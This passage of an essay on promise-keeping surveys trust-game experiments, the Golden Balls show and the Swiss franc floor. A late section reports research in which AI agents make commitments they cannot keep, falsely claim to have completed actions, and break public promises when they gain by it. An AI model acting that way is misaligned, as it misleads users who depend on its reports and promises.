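2. The tough chain would plan to fight here only if that kept this rival out. Otherwise it would do better to plan to share.
3. If this rival stays out as long as the chain has followed the tough plan so far, a weak chain will copy the plan in every earlier town.
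4. This rival therefore learns nothing from the earlier towns. His credence that the chain is tough is still too low to deter him, so he opens, which contradicts step 2.

Kreps and Wilson's result therefore depends on where the commitment comes from. Their strong chain fights by nature, so nobody has to wonder whether it secretly chose a cheaper plan. Ana resembles that chain if she cannot bring herself to name a source. But if her only reason to bind herself is that she benefits when others believe she is bound, a prosecutor with imperfect information has reason to suspect that she hasn't done it.

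Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude commitments made at random and acknowledge that this matters. If Ana makes the deposit with some probability between 0 and 1, the prosecutor is no longer certain either way, so the report can change his mind. Bagwell's game has an equilibrium of this kind that preserves the value of commitment. But Adolph and Wolfstetter note that the usual methods for choosing among equilibria select the one in which commitment is worthless. Their reason is that each player in that equilibrium would lose by doing anything else, whereas a player who randomises is indifferent between her options.

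## How well do promises predict behaviour in practice?

The prosecutors and shopkeepers in these games start with an assumed probability that somebody is committed. Economists have tried to measure how common committed people are by paying volunteers to play games in which they can make promises and then profit from breaking them. In the main experiments, about half to four-fifths of the people who made promises kept them.

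### Promises in a trust game

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired participants anonymously at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One member of each pair, A, could stay out, in which case each received $5. If A went in, the other member, B, could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B only $10, but it gave A $12 unless the die came up 1, in which case A got nothing. An A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a 1. Each pair played once, so B had no reputation to protect, and a B who cared only about money would take the $14.

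In some sessions, B could first write A a message. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version of the game in which each player got $7 if A stayed out. The table shows how many Bs chose to roll.

| Payment if A stays out | B could not write | B could write |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 44% | 67% |
| $7 | 25% | 49% |

When A could write to B instead, only 39% of Bs rolled, so messages helped only when B, who would face the temptation, sent them.

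Of the 48 Bs who wrote that they would roll, 38 (79%) did so, compared with 14 of the 43 (33%) who could have promised but didn't. If this gap arose only because people who already planned to roll were more willing to promise it, the overall rate of rolling would have been the same with and without messages, but it was 57% with them and 34% without.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much the promises added. If the people who promised nothing would have behaved the same way without messages, then those who promised would have rolled about 36% of the time without messages, compared with 79% with them. The estimate is rough partly because it pools sessions with very different results. In the $5 sessions, 75% of those who promised rolled, compared with 56% of the others, while in the $7 sessions the rates were 83% and 16%.

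Participants may also have kept their promises to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to remove this influence. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Keeping one's word or not letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg explain promise-keeping by guilt aversion, the wish to avoid disappointing people. Let t be how likely B thinks A believed a roll to be, and g be B's sensitivity to guilt. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so if B takes the $14, he thinks he has disappointed A by 10t dollars. He rolls if

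14 − g × 10t < 10

which means that g × t must be above 0.4. Suppose g is 0.6. If B thinks A gave a roll a 50% chance, g × t is 0.3 and he keeps the money. If he promises to roll and thinks this has raised her estimate to 80%, g × t is 0.48 and he rolls. The promise works only by changing what he thinks she expects.

The alternative explanation is that people prefer to keep their word, whatever the other person expects. The two explanations lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the official reads that most journalists talk in court, and comes to expect that Ana will name him. Her promise now gives her less reason to keep silent if she hates to disappoint people, but as much reason as before if she cares about keeping her word. Or suppose Ben retires and Ana takes over his source, who expects the newspaper to go on protecting him. If she hates to disappoint people,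 she would guard this man's name almost as carefully as the official's. Wanting to keep her own word would not lead her to do so, because she never promised him anything.

Charness and Dufwenberg found that Bs who rolled thought As had been more confident that they would. In the $5 sessions with messages from B, Bs who rolled guessed on average that As had put the chance of a roll at 73%, while Bs who kept the money guessed 45%. But someone who has decided to roll may assume that other people expect it, so the decision could have caused the belief, rather than the reverse.

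### Switching partners after the promise

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated the two explanations with an experiment very similar to the case of Ben's source. Vanberg had 192 students in Jena, Germany, chat in pairs by computer. A random draw then decided which student in each pair would choose whether to roll. The payoffs were the same as before, but in euros, and there was no option to stay out. Most students promised in the chat to roll if the draw picked them.

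Vanberg then gave half of the choosers a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The partners did not know, so the switch did not change what they expected. If people only want to avoid disappointing others, a promise someone else made to their partner should affect them as much as one they made themselves.

Students who faced the person they had made their promise to rolled 73% of the time (227 of 309 cases). Those who had made a promise but were then paired with someone who had received a promise from another student rolled 54% of the time (129 of 238). Their guesses about what their partners expected were nearly the same in the two cases. When the new partner had received no promise, 52% rolled, so another person's promise made almost no difference.

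Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, object that Vanberg varied expectations only by pairing people with someone to whom they had promised nothing. They kept the pairs together and varied the promisor's chance of being able to perform. After she made her promise, both people learned whether a chance device gave her a 5/6 or a 1/6 probability of being able to keep it. She alone then learned whether she could. A promisor who was able to perform might therefore face a partner with high expectations or one with low expectations, although her promise and her choices were the same in both cases.

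Promisors did more for partners who had been counting on them. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people care about someone's expectations mainly when their own promise supports those expectations. This would explain why Vanberg's students ignored expectations that someone else had created. Ederer and Stremitzer also estimate that slightly less than half of their participants were completely insensitive to guilt.

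Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied both factors at once with 192 students in Rome. They used Vanberg's game but told each pair, after the chat, that the chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%. People who had received a promise trusted it less when a switch was likely, and the promisors realised this. But promisors who kept their partners rolled 58% of the time when the partners expected less and 51% when they expected more, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

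*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) later combined Vanberg's partner switching with the original trust game, in which only B can send a message. The experiment, with 226 students in Rome, found the opposite of Vanberg's result. The table shows how many of the participants who promised to roll did so in each experiment that switched partners.

| Experiment | Faced the person they had promised | Faced someone with another person's promise | Faced someone with no promise |
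|---|---|---|---|
| Jena, promises on both sides | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Rome, promises on both sides, 25% chance of a switch | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Rome, promises on both sides, 75% chance of a switch | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Rome, promises on one side only | 74% | 70% | 59% |

In the last row, people treated a stranger's promise almost like their own, as guilt aversion predicts. In the first and third rows, their own promise made a large difference and a stranger's made almost none. The second row supports guilt aversion, but it includes only 47 cases with another person's promise and 21 with no promise. The large gap in the third row appeared only in the second half of each session.

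Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that two people who each promise to roll have in effect made an agreement, and that people may honour agreements for their own sake but keep one-sided promises to avoid disappointing the other person. They arrived at this interpretation after the fact, and they acknowledge that students in Jena and Rome may follow different norms. If they are right, Ana's silence should depend less on whether the official still expects it, because she gave her vow in return for documents, which makes it closer to an agreement.

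### Do promises change people or reveal them?

The bottom row also suggests that people who make promises may just be more generous. Bs who had promised to roll and then faced a stranger who had received no promise still rolled 59% of the time. Bs who had made no promise rolled for such strangers only 39% of the time, though neither group had promised the stranger anything. In Jena there was no such difference. Promisors rolled 52% of the time and the others 56%.

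*Promises as commitments* describes a trust game in which the experimenters replaced half of the messages with an empty sheet. People who had written a promise still behaved better than those who had not, even when nobody had read it. The paper treats this as a sign that a promise commits the person who makes it, whatever its effect on the reader. But the same result would appear if trustworthy people were more likely to write promises. According to Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, the economists Ismayilov and Potters argued in 2016 that promises do not make people trustworthy, and that one type of person is more likely to send them.

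A promise helps an observer predict what the promisor will do on either view, so this dispute matters more to someone who is thinking of asking for a promise. If promises mainly reveal who is trustworthy, a source who insists that every journalist recite the same promise will learn almost nothing from it. This fits an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg, which Ederer and Stremitzer mention, where promises had little effect when participants could only send a ready-made one instead of writing their own.

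### Promises on television

Participants in these experiments gave up only $4 or so by keeping their word. The British game show *Golden Balls*, which began in 2007, tempted contestants with much larger sums. In the final round, two contestants talked and then each secretly chose to split or steal the prize money. If both chose to split, they shared it. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything.

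*Malleable Lies* (2019) uses the show to study which statements people should believe. It classifies contestants' statements by whether they are explicit and whether they are unconditional. "I will split" is both. "I'll split if you do" is conditional, and "I'd like us both to go home happy" only implies an intention to split. Contestants who attached a condition or only implied an intention were less likely to cooperate. The study's explanation is that people dislike lying, so those who plan to steal prefer words they can later interpret as true.

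An observer should therefore pay attention to Ana's exact words. "I will never name you" leaves her little room to name the source and claim she kept her word, while "I'm not the sort of person who names sources" would arguably still be true after she had named one. Conditions need more careful treatment, because an honest journalist who foresees that a life might be at stake has a good reason to say so, and making that exception isn't a sign that she plans to talk.

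In one episode, a contestant announced that he would steal and share the money afterwards, but then chose to split. His opponent split too, so both did well even though he had broken his word. A study that measured only cooperation would count this as a success, although it would be a failure in a study of whether people did what they said.

### The Swiss franc floor

Institutions make vows too. On 6 September 2011, the Swiss National Bank announced that it would no longer tolerate an exchange rate below 1.20 francs per euro. Investors worried about the euro had been buying francs, which drove up the franc, hurting Swiss exporters and threatening to push prices down. The bank said it would buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities to defend the floor. It could always create the francs it needed, whereas a country propping up a falling currency can run out of foreign money.

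The floor lasted for more than three years. On 18 December 2014 the bank repeated that it would defend the floor with the utmost determination, but on 15 January 2015 it dropped the floor without warning. By the end of that day, a euro was worth about one franc.

The bank explained that the franc was less overvalued than in 2011, and that the euro had fallen considerably against the dollar and taken the franc down with it. It described the floor as an exceptional and temporary measure. Investors also expected the European Central Bank to start buying government bonds on a large scale, which it announced a week later. These purchases would probably have weakened the euro further and forced the Swiss bank to buy many more euros to hold the floor.

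Whether this was a breach depends on what the vow covered. The bank could say the emergency that justified the floor had passed. But people had relied on the floor to protect them from a weak euro, so the euro's weakening was a poor reason to remove it.

The bank's record would not have helped anyone predict the date. The bank had kept the floor for more than 1,200 days, so on the last evening Laplace's rule would have given a chance of about 1 in 1,200 that it would end the next day. But on many of those days the euro was well above 1.20 francs, and keeping the promise cost the bank nothing.

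The assurance in December was not much better as evidence. If the bank had admitted that it was thinking of dropping the floor, investors would have rushed to sell it euros at 1.20 francs while they could. The bank therefore had reason to give the same assurance whether it meant to defend the floor for years or was about to give up.

Prices in financial markets can be more informative, because traders lose money when they are wrong. An option to sell euros at 1.15 francs pays nothing if the rate is still above 1.20 when it expires, so a trader who was certain of the floor would pay nothing for it. Suppose a contract pays 100 francs if the euro is below 1.20 francs in three months. If it costs 5 francs, traders' betting rate for the floor failing is 5%. The true figure might be lower, because a company that would suffer badly without the floor may pay extra for insurance. The price can also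 rise as circumstances change, even if the bank's promise doesn't change.

### Promises that an agent cannot carry out

Language-model agents, programs built on the models behind chatbots, sometimes promise things they cannot do. A chatbot may offer to remind a user about the rent tomorrow although it runs only when the user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests of this kind. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of their responses, either by promising something impossible or by claiming to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more advanced OpenAI model that also judged the responses, including its own, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was low mostly because it explained what it could not do. The automatic checker reported too many failures, but after correction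 the small models' rate was still at least 31.5%. Telling the small models about their limits reduced their failure rate to 25.0%. When they had a scheduling tool, the same information did not help, and they still promised some reminders without setting them. Tang and colleagues also cite research from 2026 in which models broke public promises they could have kept, because they gained by breaking them. Anyone predicting an agent's behaviour should therefore check separately whether it is able to keep its promise and whether it has a motive to break it.

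### From a group to one person

These rates describe groups. As with Ana's tests, Vanberg's 73% could mean that every student was equally likely to keep each promise, or that some always kept their promises and others never did. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that some people feel no guilt and others feel a good deal, which suggests that people do differ, though probably less sharply than that.

The experiments are more useful for estimating how much a promise should change an observer's mind. In Charness and Dufwenberg's sessions with messages from B, 73% of the people who rolled had promised to, compared with 26% of those who did not roll. Promises were therefore about 2.9 times as common among those who rolled. If the editor thought a journalist was as likely to talk as to keep silent, a promise of the same evidential strength would raise his estimate that she would keep silent from 50%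 to about 74%. He should not apply the same factor to his 95% confidence in Ana if he already took her vow into account in reaching that figure.

Even this factor may not carry over to her case. The students made their promises to strangers and acted on them within the hour, and the trust game was designed so that a partner who got nothing could not be sure why. Ana knows the official, and he would probably find out if she named him, which should make her more reliable than the students. But she may have to keep her promise for decades, and a month in jail is far worse than losing $4. None of these experiments raised the temptation after the promise was made, so they don't show how quickly promise-keeping declines as temptation grows.

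These experiments also can't support a probability of zero. If all 48 of Charness and Dufwenberg's promisors had kept their promises, a breach rate as high as 6% would have been compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to observe about 30,000 promises without a breach. Even if Ana were one of those 30,000 people, the data would include only one promise that she had kept.
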